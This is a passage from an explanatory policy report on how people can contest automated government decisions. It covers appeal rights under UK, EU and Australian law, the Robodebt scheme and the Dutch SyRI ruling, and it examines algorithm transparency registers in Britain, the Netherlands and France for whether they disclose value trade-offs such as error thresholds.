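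The UK government's 2023 white paper set out five principles for regulators, including "contestability and redress", which covers decisions that cause harm or create a material risk of it. In its 2025 framework for the public sector, the government says affected people should be able to "contest outcomes that are incorrect" and seek redress for "erroneous or unjust" ones. The word "unjust" could cover an objection to values, while "incorrect" implies that there was a correct answer. Agencies that signed New Zealand's charter promised a way to challenge or appeal decisions informed by algorithms, but the charter does not specify the grounds for a challenge or a reviewer's powers.

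The legal rights are narrower. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have a legal or similarly significant effect. Article 22 expressly gives people a right to contest such decisions if they rest on the person's consent or are needed for a contract. A benefits agency would normally rely on a statute instead, and Article 22 then requires only that the statute contain "suitable measures" to protect people. In 2018 guidelines, European data protection regulators said a reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the decision and must consider any new information the person provides.

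The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the United Kingdom's version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. They permit more automated decisions than before, but let people make representations, obtain human intervention and contest a significant decision, whether or not it rests on a statute. These safeguards apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. The British regulator advises that a person's involvement counts only if they have the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation.

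| Text | Who may challenge | Trigger | What a reviewer may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: ethics principles | People affected individually or as a group | Significant impact | Not specified |
| Australia: guidance for agencies | Individuals, groups, communities and businesses | Legal or significant effect, materially influenced by AI | The decision (merits review); an unlawful decision (judicial review) |
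| UK: 2023 principle | Users, affected third parties and others in the AI life cycle | Harm or material risk of harm | Left to regulators |
| UK: 2025 framework | People affected | Incorrect or unjust outcome | The decision |
| New Zealand: charter | Not specified | Decision informed by an algorithm | Not specified |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The person the data describe | Solely automated decision with a significant effect | The decision |
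| UK: rules under the 2025 Act | The person the data describe | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The decision |

An agency can therefore keep a decision outside the scope of European and British data protection rights by having an official make it, provided the official does more than sign it. (In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.) The Australian and New Zealand texts avoid this gap but are not themselves enforceable.

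The texts also differ in which of the claimant's five objections they would admit.

| Text | Facts | Applying the rule | Accuracy | Threshold or weighting | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: ethics principles | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps, as part of "use" | Perhaps, as part of "use" |
| Australia: guidance for agencies | Yes | Yes | If it affected the decision | If unlawful | If unlawful |
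| UK: 2023 principle | Yes, if harmful | Yes, if harmful | Perhaps | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| UK: 2025 framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, in an independent review | Perhaps, in an independent review |
| New Zealand: charter | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| GDPR and UK rules | Yes | Yes | If it affected the decision | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

All the texts let people dispute the facts or how an agency applied a rule, at least in some cases, but none expressly lets them dispute a threshold. The closest Britain comes is advice that teams should, "where appropriate", arrange independent reviews that can challenge decisions about the system itself. A reviewer could question the threshold, but the framework does not give claimants the right to start a review.

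The National AI Centre's guidance for industry also recommends that organisations review the challenges they receive, both to find systemic risks and to improve the complaints process. An agency that did this might notice that hundreds of honest people with scores between 10 and 20 per cent had complained. But the guidance is voluntary, and the organisation decides what counts as a systemic problem.

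### What people meant by contestability

Australian officials proposed their principles in April 2019 and received more than 130 written submissions in response. For *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021), Lyons read all 116 that the government had permission to publish and found that 65 used terms such as "contest", "appeal", "redress" or "compensation". She coded the relevant passages and grouped them into themes. Most submissions came from academics and companies, so they are weak evidence of what benefit claimants would want.

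Organisations disagreed about what contestability was for, and they did not divide neatly by sector. Some treated it as a democratic right, and others as a tool for achieving fairness or accountability. This matters in practice because an agency that sees contestability merely as a means to transparency might publish an explanation and consider its duty done. The Law Council of Australia thought proper contestability was impossible unless people could enforce it.

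Most submissions proposed using the procedures that already exist for challenging human decisions, such as internal complaints, ombudsmen, tribunals and courts. National Australia Bank wanted the same rules of accountability and liability for automated and human decisions, and radiologists wanted to keep the existing routes for medical complaints. Many submissions asked for human review, but the bank warned that a person who remakes a decision may introduce bias and that another reviewer might not reach the same result.

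A smaller group wanted to extend challenges to a system's design, including its training data and decision rules. Deakin University suggested this might require new institutions that let people object collectively as well as individually. Others favoured class actions, because systems are more likely to harm people as members of a group, and discrimination is hard to detect from one case. Members of KPMG's Future AI Forum thought the burden should not rest solely on victims. Lyons and colleagues agree, and call contestability the last line of defence.

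### Designing systems to be contested

Other researchers want to build ways to challenge decisions into the software. Lyons and colleagues describe a system that Hirsch and others developed for assessing psychotherapists. The therapists could trace a rating to the evidence for it, see its confidence level, and record their disagreement. Almada's "contestability by design" would involve affected people in development so that fewer of them need to appeal later. Almada also suggests that a trusted third party's algorithm could review decisions automatically, which might help an agency with thousands of appeals. But if that algorithm only checked whether the agency had followed its own rules, it would approve every decision that correctly applied a bad threshold.

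Researchers who study "recourse" have designed lists of changes a person could make to get a different result. A rejected borrower might learn that she would qualify if she paid off one credit card. This is practical help, but it assumes the original decision was right. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano add that a person also needs an appeal in case the data were faulty. Neither remedy would help a borrower who thinks the lender gives missed repayments too much weight relative to wrongly refused loans.

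In official guidance since October 2025, the National AI Centre has advised Australian developers to include "system-level mechanisms" through which people can understand, challenge and appeal both the use of AI and its decisions. Terry Carney, an emeritus professor of law at the University of Sydney, is more doubtful about relying on legal safeguards and good design. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), he argues that government welfare systems also need political and managerial controls because legal remedies have limited effect on their own, as he has experienced first-hand.

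### Robodebt

From the mid-2010s until 2020, the Australian government used a scheme popularly known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, calculated a person's entitlement from their income in each fortnight, while the tax office held a total for the whole year. Robodebt's software divided the annual total by the number of fortnights, compared the average with what the person had reported, and raised a debt if the two did not match.

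Suppose a man earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and received benefits for the other 13 fortnights. He truthfully reported no income in that period. His annual income was $26,000, so the software would attribute $1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 (a simplified version of the real rules), he seems to have received $450 too much each time:

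0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450, and 13 × $450 = $5,850.

A man who owes nothing receives a bill for $5,850. Averaging gives the right fortnightly income only if a person earned the same amount every fortnight. Carney notes that the departments already held data showing that many recipients had unsteady incomes. An expert in LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an article for lawyers, explained that Centrelink had to be satisfied that someone was overpaid in a particular fortnight, which an annual figure could not show.

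The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. The law required the government to prove a debt, but the scheme made recipients disprove one, sometimes by finding payslips that were several years old. A person who didn't answer, perhaps because the letter had gone to an old address, could end up with a debt based on the average. This was a value judgement about who should bear the risk of error, since it protected the government from missing debts by exposing innocent people to false ones. The letters did not explain the basis of the debts, so recipients could not easily tell whether to challenge them, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2023).

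Carney reports that robodebt raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, and that the government had to repay or write off $1.751 billion. A further settlement in 2025 cost $548.5 million. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, and that several people took their own lives while it was pursuing them for false debts. The amount recovered averages about $2,000 per person, which is a lot for someone on benefits but much less than a court case would usually cost.

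### Why successful appeals did not stop it

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and many who did won. On 8 March 2017 Carney, then a tribunal member, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful. The Robodebt Royal Commission later counted at least 424 tribunal cases about income averaging, as a minister noted in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. That is about one case for every 1,900 debts.

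A tribunal decision settled only the case before it. If the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, disagreed with a ruling, it could appeal to the tribunal's second tier, where the case would become public. Instead, it cancelled that person's debt and carried on as before. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". Because the department did not appeal, the public did not learn how many cases it was losing.

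The rulings did not necessarily reach the people who could have acted on them. A manager of the department's appeals branch told the Royal Commission that her 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. Her concern about workload was fair, but it did little to excuse missing a pattern in hundreds of cases about the same method.

Meanwhile, the scheme expanded. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews of recipients' incomes under the version used before 2017, 681,292 under a version that began in early 2017, and 247,459 under another from October 2018. About 81 per cent of the reviews belonged to the two later versions, although the Royal Commission found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent at the beginning of 2017.

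Court action was slow for a similar reason. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government reduced it to zero, leaving her little to argue about. Deanna Amato's lawyers kept a second case going, and that November the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. A class action, in which many people sue together, was settled, and the scheme ended in mid-2020.

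Robodebt is an imperfect test of whether people can contest values. Reasonable people may disagree about how many false flags to accept, but they would not defend a method that produces false debts through bad arithmetic, and the scheme was also illegal. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected the method on clear legal grounds, yet the department continued to use it. This failure of individual appeals is more worrying because a claimant who objected to a lawful threshold would have a much weaker case.

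### What the Royal Commission recommended

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends ways to challenge both individual decisions and the systems that produce them. Commissioner Catherine Holmes wanted a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear path to review and plain explanations on departments' websites. She also recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that a new or existing body have the power to audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and ease of use. She said debt collectors should generally wait while someone disputes a debt.

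Holmes made several recommendations meant to stop departments from ignoring the tribunal. Officials should identify rulings that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior staff. The tribunal's successor should publish important social security decisions, including those made at first instance. Holmes also wanted the government to bring back the Administrative Review Council, which wrote Australia's 2004 principles on automation.

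These reforms would make it much harder to hide a faulty method. They are less clear about what should happen when a method works as intended but rests on a disputed judgement. An auditor with a mandate to examine fairness could ask why an agency accepts ten false flags for each fraud it detects, but the recommendation does not require the agency to justify that number or the auditor to judge it. Similarly, in a joint submission about Robodebt, UNSW Allens Hub (2023) proposed that people should be able to appeal an automated decision, for example because of an error of fact or an incorrectly applied rule.

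### Reform by late 2026

In November 2023 the government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle, and promised the legal framework. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal in October 2024. It has an appeals panel for cases of wider significance, and other members must take account of the panel's guidance decisions. The government also re-established the Administrative Review Council. Carney concludes that people again have adequate ways to correct individual errors. He sees some promise in the measures against systemic harm, but considers them untested and too weak to address its deeper causes.

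The law on automation has moved slowly. Officials consulted the public from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). BTW Media reported that an official update in March 2026 still listed the framework and related audit work as unfinished. In July, the government made the framework one of its five AI safety priorities and assigned the Attorney-General to develop it, iTnews reported.

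Besides restricting the automation of discretion, Kate Chaney's bill of September 2026 would create a public register of systems and let the Commonwealth Ombudsman review and audit them, according to OPAX. The audit power could let the Ombudsman examine a threshold without waiting for an appeal. But governments can usually block bills from independent members, and The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported that the government had still not committed to introducing safeguards. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that parliament took only a week that September to pass a bill on payments from the Robodebt settlement.

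After complaints about the aged care tool that assessors could not override, the government allowed some human correction. Kate Chaney MP objects in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), a statement promoting her bill, that this applies only to results that are "clearly incorrect". An assessor could presumably correct a result if the tool had overlooked a woman's dementia. But if the tool recorded her dementia and gave it less weight than her ability to walk, the result might not be clearly incorrect, even if most assessors would have weighed the two differently.

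### A challenge to a whole system

In the Netherlands, campaigners challenged an automated system as a whole. The government had created SyRI (System Risk Indication), which let public bodies combine data about people's work, taxes, benefits, debts, housing and much else. Software compared the data with a risk model and identified people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Officials used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil liberties groups, joined by a trade union, sued the state. They did not need to show that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone.

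On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the government could use new technology for it, but they required a fair balance between that aim and any interference with privacy. The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so the judges could not check how the model worked or whether it discriminated. The government also did not automatically tell people that the software had flagged them, which made it hard to defend themselves. The court declared that the relevant provisions had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal.

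This judgment had a wider effect than hundreds of Australian tribunal rulings because the claimants challenged the system's legal basis rather than a single result. Dutch courts can set aside an act of parliament that conflicts with a human rights treaty. Australian federal courts have no equivalent power, but they can find that an agency acted without legal authority, as they eventually did with Robodebt.

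Even so, the judges ruled only that the government had not justified the balance it had struck in SyRI. They did not choose different values, see the system's threshold or decide whether its risk reports counted as automated decisions under Article 22. The ruling left parliament free to try again, and it later passed a broader law on data sharing between public bodies, which critics call "Super SyRI". A court can thus require a government to reconsider a value judgement, but the new judgement may be similar to the old one.

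### Should an appeal reopen policy?

There are good reasons not to let an individual appeal change a threshold. If tribunal members each applied the threshold they preferred, their decisions would be as inconsistent as those of investigators who each applied their own ratio. Tribunal members also have no mandate to decide how much fraud the public should tolerate. Australian tribunals take this view of government policy in general. Since a 1979 ruling, they have normally applied a minister's lawful policy unless it would produce an injustice in the particular case.

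Appeals also reveal only one kind of error. People the software wrongly flags have a reason to appeal, but people whose fraud it misses do not. An agency that adjusted its threshold only in response to appeals would keep raising it, without hearing from the taxpayers and other claimants who bear the cost of missed fraud.

The objection is convincing as long as somebody with proper authority has chosen the policy and people can challenge it elsewhere. A threshold that a contractor copied from the software's default settings has no democratic mandate for a tribunal to respect. If individual appeals are the only remedy, they may hardly affect the system. The benefits agency's low threshold wrongly flags 1,000 honest claimants. If 5 per cent of them appeal and all of them win, 950 get no remedy, and the share of honest claimants wrongly flagged falls only from 10.5 to 10 per cent. The people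 who appeal are also likely to have the most time, money and confidence. The AI Now Institute, an American research group whose work Lyons and colleagues cite, found that governments have pointed to the existence of appeals as a reason to resist oversight and reform.

Collective challenges suit disputes about thresholds better than individual appeals, because the people deciding can consider everyone the system affects, including those who would lose from a change. Class actions, lawsuits by campaign groups and ombudsman audits all allow this, though courts can generally intervene only when a policy breaks the law. If a threshold is lawful but disputed, a tribunal could correct the individual decision and refer the wider objection to a body that can change the policy. That body would also need a duty to reply, since Centrelink's lawyers received hundreds of rulings and were free to ignore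 them.

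## What do transparency rules reveal about value choices?

People can object to a threshold only if they know that somebody set one. Several governments now require or encourage public bodies to publish details of the algorithms they use. Depending on what these bodies have to disclose, this could expose a value judgement before anyone has to appeal against its results.

### Existence, reasoning and values

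An agency might disclose that a system exists, how it reached a result, or which value judgements it rests on. Jamie Grace wrote in evidence to the Committee on Standards in Public Life that in 2018 he could find no clear information on Kent Police's website about EBIT, the system that recommends which reported crimes to investigate. A burglary victim could not easily have learned that software had advised the force to shelve her case. If the force had published a notice, she would have known about the software but not why it rated her case poorly. Even an explanation of the rating, perhaps that nobody saw the burglar, would not tell her how the force weighed officers' time against the chance of solving the case.

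In their submission to the same inquiry, Nyrup and colleagues use the term "causal explanation" for an account of why a prediction is reliable. For a policing system that predicts crime partly from litter, this would cover why litter helps predict crime, whereas a value explanation would show what the police want their patrols to achieve and what they are willing to give up for it, such as attention to financial fraud.

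### A three-part test

Value transparency means openness about the judgements behind a system. According to Nyrup and colleagues, it requires at least three things: the ends the system is designed to optimise, the constraints on how it may pursue them, and the trade-offs it makes between values, including how well it performs for different groups and types of case. The benefits agency could meet this test with a short statement:

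- **Ends:** The software looks for overpayments. It does not look for people who receive too little.
- **Means:** It does not use nationality, and nobody loses a payment until an investigator has read the file.
- **Trade-offs:** The agency considers one missed irregular claim as bad as nine false flags, so it flags claims that score above 10 per cent. Last year it flagged 1,000 of 9,500 honest claimants, or 9 per cent of the honest men and 12 per cent of the honest women.

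A claimant could disagree with a system's value choices without knowing how the model works. Nyrup and colleagues think openness about these choices may be easier to achieve than a full causal explanation, because it depends largely on the judgements of designers and developers, whom an agency can ask.

### Can value transparency replace causal explanation?

Nyrup and colleagues also argue that causal explanations help engineers find faults and predict when a system will be reliable, but that reliability is only a means to the system's objectives. They claim that if officials are fully open about the value judgements a system relies on, and validate that it respects them, "causal explainability becomes irrelevant". Medicine offers some support for this. Doctors prescribed lithium for decades with little idea how it worked, because trials had shown its benefits and risks.

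But validation is difficult without causal knowledge. Agencies usually test a system on past cases. If the police test their litter-based system in spring and the refuse collectors strike in summer, the system may rate every street as dangerous, and the police could not have foreseen this from the spring results. Someone who understood why litter had predicted crime could have expected the problem.

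Limits on how a system makes decisions are also hard to check from results alone. The benefits agency's software might exclude nationality, as required, but use the language in which people fill in their forms, which is nearly equivalent to nationality. An auditor would see that it flagged foreign nationals more often, but she would see the same pattern if it relied only on irregular earnings and foreign nationals happened to have more of them. To tell these cases apart, she would have to know how the software reached its scores.

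*AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, suggests that the law might ban a public system if its engineers cannot explain how or why it made an error. Such a ban could exclude systems that Nyrup and colleagues would accept. Their more modest claim, that explaining value choices matters even more when a full causal explanation is unavailable, is easier to defend.

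### Values the designers don't know about

The three-part test relies on designers knowing which judgements they have made. At the hospital whose software shifted resources away from gravely ill patients, a designer who honestly listed the system's constraints would have left out the one nobody had thought of, and the list would have looked complete.

Results can reveal what such a list omits, which is a good reason to include performance in the test. If a hospital published outcomes by severity of illness, the shift would be visible. But someone has to choose which groups to compare, and that choice is another value judgement. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, so a council that allocated 3,000 school places would have fewer than three children in each on average. No team could test every combination for fairness. Outsiders may choose different groups if they can get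 the data. ProPublica found the unequal errors in COMPAS by comparing individual scores with later arrests rather than relying on a statement from its maker.

### The British standard

Britain's main disclosure rule is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template that public bodies fill in for each tool and publish on a central website. The government introduced it in November 2021 and made it mandatory for departments in February 2024. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) extends the duty to arm's-length bodies (those that work at some distance from ministers) if they deal with the public. The duty covers tools that interact with the public or significantly influence decisions about people, including tools that only score or sort cases. A department therefore can't avoid publication by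 having an official make the final decision, although doing so lets it avoid some data protection rights.

Agencies have to publish a record only when they pilot or use a tool. Officials encourage teams to start filling in the template during design, but these drafts stay internal, so the public usually learns about a threshold after someone has set it.

Few agencies published records at first. A parliamentary question in June 2023 mentioned six records, and the minister's answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), showed that the government had no comprehensive view of the tools in use. According to Whittaker's *How is AI being used in UK government?*, there were seven records when the government announced the mandate, and only two more appeared before a later batch. An official responsible for the standard told the Open Government Partnership, an international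 body that promotes transparency, that teams who agreed in a meeting to submit records would not necessarily do so immediately.

The total passed 70 in May 2025, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, and reached 125 by April 2026, as reported in the OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI*. A count in Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* found 136 records from 73 public bodies. (In November 2025 a minister told parliament there were "over 36", possibly because the government had announced a batch of exactly 36 that spring.)

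These totals don't show what share of tools has a record, because nobody has published a complete list of tools. The Government Digital Service reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for every relevant tool they had identified as of March that year. That was an improvement, but it left out tools that departments had overlooked or adopted after March, as well as those of arm's-length bodies, such as the prison and probation service. Under the UK government's current guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, an agency can also meet its commitment by showing how it plans to publish a record.

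### What a record contains

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) explains a template in which teams describe a tool's purpose and benefits, the process it replaced, the alternatives considered, the role of staff, the model, the data and the risks. Teams report performance using the measures they find most useful, along with any tests for bias across groups. The template has no field specifically for limits on how a tool may achieve its purpose or for the relative harm of different errors. Most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information, which leaves little time to reconsider the choices they describe. The Government Digital Service launched a revised version of the standard in May 2025.

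Officials illustrate the template with an invented council that uses software to allocate secondary school places. The example explains the software's goals fairly well, listing three in order of priority: giving as many children as possible their preferred school, minimising total travel time, and placing siblings together.

Even so, using total journey time involves a choice that is easy to miss. Suppose one allocation gives three children journeys of 10, 10 and 70 minutes, and another gives each child a journey of 35 minutes. The first takes 90 minutes in total and the second 105, so the software selects the first. A parent who thinks no child should travel for over an hour would prefer the second. The council could have added a maximum journey time, which would be a constraint on means, but the example has none.

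The invented council is also open about a trade-off between groups. It measures whether children get their preferred school equally often regardless of sex or religion, and reconfigures the model if "parity" falls below 0.85. If parity means the lower rate divided by the higher, and 80 per cent of girls get their preferred school, the council will accept a rate as low as 68 per cent for boys (0.85 × 80). With 1,500 girls and 1,500 boys, 180 fewer boys than girls would get their preferred school. The example doesn't explain why the threshold is 0.85 instead of 0.95. It also lists disability as a sensitive attribute but sets no parity threshold for it.

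A team that followed this example would reveal far more than the template requires. But the council also warns parents that an appeal is likely to succeed only if it shows that the council applied its admissions criteria incorrectly. A parent who objected to the order of the objectives would therefore have no effective way to challenge it, despite knowing exactly what it was.

### Three published records

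A tool's stated purpose can leave many value choices open. The UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) describes a tool that identifies possible non-compliance in MOT tests, the annual safety checks on vehicles, so that inspectors know which garages to visit first. This purpose is rather broad, because a garage can break the rules either by passing a dangerous car or by failing a sound one to sell repairs. The description does not specify which offence matters more, what information inspectors may use, or how many honest garages they are willing to disturb.

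The same announcement includes a Foreign Office tool that suggests guidance and services to British people abroad at any hour, without a call to a consulate. The trade-off that matters most to users is how readily the tool should refer them to staff. If it refers too few people, a traveller who has been assaulted may get only a link to a web page. If it refers too many, staff will spend their time answering questions about lost luggage. The summary makes the tool's purpose clear but gives neither a threshold for referral nor a balance between these risks.

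The third record is for the Home Office's Complexity Application Routing Solution, which routes visit visa applications. In the press release that listed the tool, the UK government said that when officials use tools to make quicker decisions, the records show how trained staff are still involved in those decisions. But the list gives only the tool's name, so readers can't tell from it what makes an application complex or whether complex ones wait longer. Nationality is a concern because in 2020 the Home Office abandoned an earlier visa-sorting tool after campaigners went to court over its use of nationality.

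| Tool | Ends announced | Limits on means announced | Trade-offs announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOT risk rating | Find possible non-compliance and prioritise visits | None | None |
| Consular services | Suggest help at any hour without a phone call | None | None |
| Visit visa routing | Implied by the name | Staff remain behind decisions | None |

These are summaries, and a full record can include much more. But the template doesn't require a team to provide the information missing from the last two columns, so an agency can complete every field without saying which errors it considers worse.

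### Design records and suppliers' assumptions

The UK Government comes closer to value transparency in its 2025 ethics framework. It tells teams to keep detailed records of "all the design decisions and assumptions" behind a system, and it defines process transparency to include information about decisions made during design, development and deployment. Suppliers must be able to explain the logic and assumptions built into their tools. A contractor who had set the benefits agency's threshold at the software's default of 50 per cent would have to disclose this if an official asked.

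But the official has to know to ask. The government suggests more than a dozen questions for suppliers, including on accuracy, training data, known bias and performance across demographic groups, but none about the relative harm of different errors. Its examples of design decisions to record include the user need, the responsible senior official and the relationship with the supplier. It also treats keeping records and publishing them as separate tasks, so an agency could carefully document the harm of different errors without ever showing that record to claimants.

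### The Dutch register

The Dutch government opened its national algorithm register in December 2022. Organisations describe an algorithm's goal and impact, its legal basis, the data it uses, how it works and how people can intervene. Under a heading for considerations (*afwegingen*), they also set out the advantages and disadvantages of using the algorithm and why they think its use is justified. This heading prompts officials to discuss a trade-off, which the British template doesn't do directly. But officials can complete the section by comparing the whole system with having no system, for example by writing that faster checks outweigh the loss of privacy, without comparing a low threshold with a high one.

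When the register opened, there was no general legal duty to publish in it, and coverage was poor. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 central government organisations had 433 AI systems, including experiments, and had registered only 5 per cent of them. A well-designed heading in the register is of little use to people affected by unregistered systems.

### France and Parcoursup

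French law comes closest to requiring an agency to quantify its trade-offs. Under the Digital Republic Act of 2016 and a decree of 2017, an authority must tell people when it has used an algorithm to make an individual decision about them. If they ask, it must explain how much the algorithm contributed, what data it used, what operations it performed, and what parameters and any weights were applied to their case. Larger public bodies must also publish the main rules of such algorithms online. The law makes exceptions for matters such as state security and the detection of offences.

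A weight can express a value judgement precisely. If a housing office awards 10 points for overcrowding and 5 for each year on the waiting list, it has decided that overcrowding is worth two years of waiting, and an applicant can see that judgement and disagree with it.

The best-known test of French transparency is Parcoursup, the national platform for university admissions, which opened in 2018. Each course ranks its applicants, and a national algorithm then adjusts the order to meet quotas, such as a minimum share of students with need-based scholarships. If the minimum is 20 per cent, at least one in five of the candidates up to any point in the order of offers must hold a scholarship, until no scholarship holders remain. The government published the code for this stage in 2018, so anyone can see how it balances a course's own ranking against wider access.

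The ranking itself was much less open. Many courses used spreadsheets to score applicants before a committee reviewed the results. To protect the secrecy of the committees' deliberations, parliament exempted these local methods from the general rule. Rejected applicants could ask for the criteria and the reasons for their own result. In 2020 the national audit office reported that some courses had taken an applicant's school into account. This could correct for generous marking, but it could also penalise a good student for attending a poor school. That April, after a challenge by a students' union, the Constitutional Council upheld the exemption but required institutions to publish their criteria after each admissions round and to state how far they had used algorithms.

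Even published weights can mislead applicants about how much each criterion matters. Suppose a course scores grades and motivation out of 20 and weights them at 70 and 30 per cent, which suggests that grades matter a little over twice as much. If applicants' grades range from 8 to 18, grades can separate two applicants by up to 7 points (0.7 × 10). If the committee gives everyone 15 or 16 for motivation, motivation can separate them by at most 0.3 points (0.3 × 1). The largest gap from grades is then about 23 times the largest gap from motivation. To work this out, an applicant would need to know the spread of marks as well as the weights.

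Publishing weights also works better for a points formula than for a machine learning model. HART, the tool Durham police used to predict reoffending, combined many decision trees, so no single number showed how much a previous arrest counted. But HART did have explicit values for how serious each type of error was, and the police could have published those in one line.

| Rule | Ends | Limits on means | Trade-offs |
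|---|---|---|---|
| UK: ATRS | Purpose and benefits | No dedicated field | Performance; alternatives considered |
| Netherlands: algorithm register | Goal and impact | Legal basis; human intervention | Advantages and disadvantages of use |
| France: duty to explain | Not a separate item | Data used and operations performed | Parameters and weights |

### Gaming

Officials reasonably fear that openness will help people cheat. In its guidance on the transparency standard, the UK government warns that someone might change their behaviour to avoid a fraud warning, and advises teams to give less detail about technical design or data. It adds that information about how a tool fits into the wider decision may still be safe to publish.

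Most of what the three-part test requires falls on the safe side of that line. A dishonest claimant who learns that the agency considers a miss as bad as nine false flags would still need to know the indicators to work out how to get a score below 10 per cent. Some indicators are also hard to exploit. In 2023 the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net examined older versions of the software that selects family benefit claimants for checks, and found that a low income raised a person's score, which few people could avoid by earning more.

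Catch rates are riskier to publish. The benefits agency's high threshold misses half of all irregular claims, and publishing that might tempt people to cheat if they had assumed they were more likely to be caught. The agency could withhold this figure and still publish its error costs and the share of honest claimants it flags, since neither reveals how much fraud it misses.

### Commercial secrecy

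Suppliers may object that disclosure would give away their work. Crofton Black of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism told the Committee on Standards in Public Life that he had asked public authorities how they chose services from G-Cloud, an online marketplace for government technology. Nine authorities, 23 per cent of those first asked, provided some record of the process. The Home Office refused a narrowed request because disclosure might harm its own commercial interests and those of its suppliers. The Foreign Office answered a similar request with hundreds of pages, so it was possible to release the information.

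The government has made its policy on the ATRS firmer. It warns departments that using the commercial exemption too broadly would undermine the standard, and it expects suppliers seeking public contracts to accept this degree of openness. In Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), a minister confirms that suppliers must provide enough information for a record, with exemptions that take commercial sensitivities into account.

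A supplier may have good reason to keep its code secret, but it has only a weak case for concealing how harmful a public body considers a false accusation. The public body should have made that judgement itself, and if the supplier made it instead, claimants have even more reason to know.

Exemptions can also reinforce one another. Departments can leave out of a record anything that freedom of information law would let them withhold. In an information-rights case described by the ICO, Britain's information regulator, the Department for Work and Pensions cited this rule. If departments use freedom of information law to justify omitting details from a record, then cite the record's exemptions to refuse requests for those details, nobody may ever weigh the public interest in disclosing a particular threshold.

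### Records that nobody reads

Critics doubt that publication achieves much even when agencies comply. Mackenzie-Gray Scott argues that disclosure may not produce a meaningful explanation, because some information is proprietary, some needs an expert to interpret it, and people may expect more than anyone can provide. Search options on the UK government's *Algorithmic transparency records* page are also limited. Visitors can filter by organisation, government function, technical capability, stage of development or region, but they can't search for every tool set to catch more fraud even if it raises more false alarms.

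Transparency doesn't depend on claimants reading the records, and most never will. The government wrote the short opening section for the general public and expects journalists, campaigners and other public bodies to read the rest. A reporter who finds a nine-to-one ratio can tell thousands of people about it, but she can't find it if the record describes the software's architecture in detail and leaves out the ratio.

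In March 2026 the Government Digital Service evaluated how well the records increase public understanding of government algorithms and trust in them. Understanding is a sensible measure, but trust is a doubtful one because people who understand a record might trust the algorithm less, for example if the record shows that an agency investigates one honest claimant in ten.

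## How are officials told to weigh conflicting values before a system is used?

An agency can publish how much weight it gives each kind of error only if somebody has first decided those weights. Many governments therefore ask project teams to complete an impact assessment before they use a system. The team answers set questions, or holds a structured discussion, about the system's effects and the reasons for its design. But good principles can conflict, and listing them does not rank them. For example, the benefits agency might want to record claimants' ethnicity so it can check whether its software wrongly flags some groups more than others. This would serve fairness, but many claimants would consider it an intrusion on their privacy.

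### Three answers to a conflict

In *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges*, the philosopher Petersen (2021) distinguishes three kinds of conflict. A conceptual conflict concerns the meaning of one value, such as whether discrimination requires a hostile attitude. An internal conflict is between two values in the same guidelines. An external conflict is between a value in the guidelines and one they leave out. For example, a bail tool might respect privacy, transparency and non-discrimination but lead to the release of more people who go on to hurt someone, and the guidelines may not mention the well-being of victims. Petersen adds that if officials refused to use AI whenever values conflicted, they would probably never use it.

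His main example is a tool that predicts reoffending to help judges decide sentences. It is more accurate than judges alone, but its maker keeps the factors it uses secret and would not develop it if it had to disclose them. No open tool is as accurate. Suppose the secret tool misjudges 300 of every 1,000 offenders and the best open tool misjudges 350.

The conflict may be superficial and disappear once people specify what they want. If transparency only requires letting a court's own experts inspect the tool, the company might agree. If it requires letting an offender see why the tool rated him as dangerous, the conflict is genuine, and Petersen considers three ways to deal with it.

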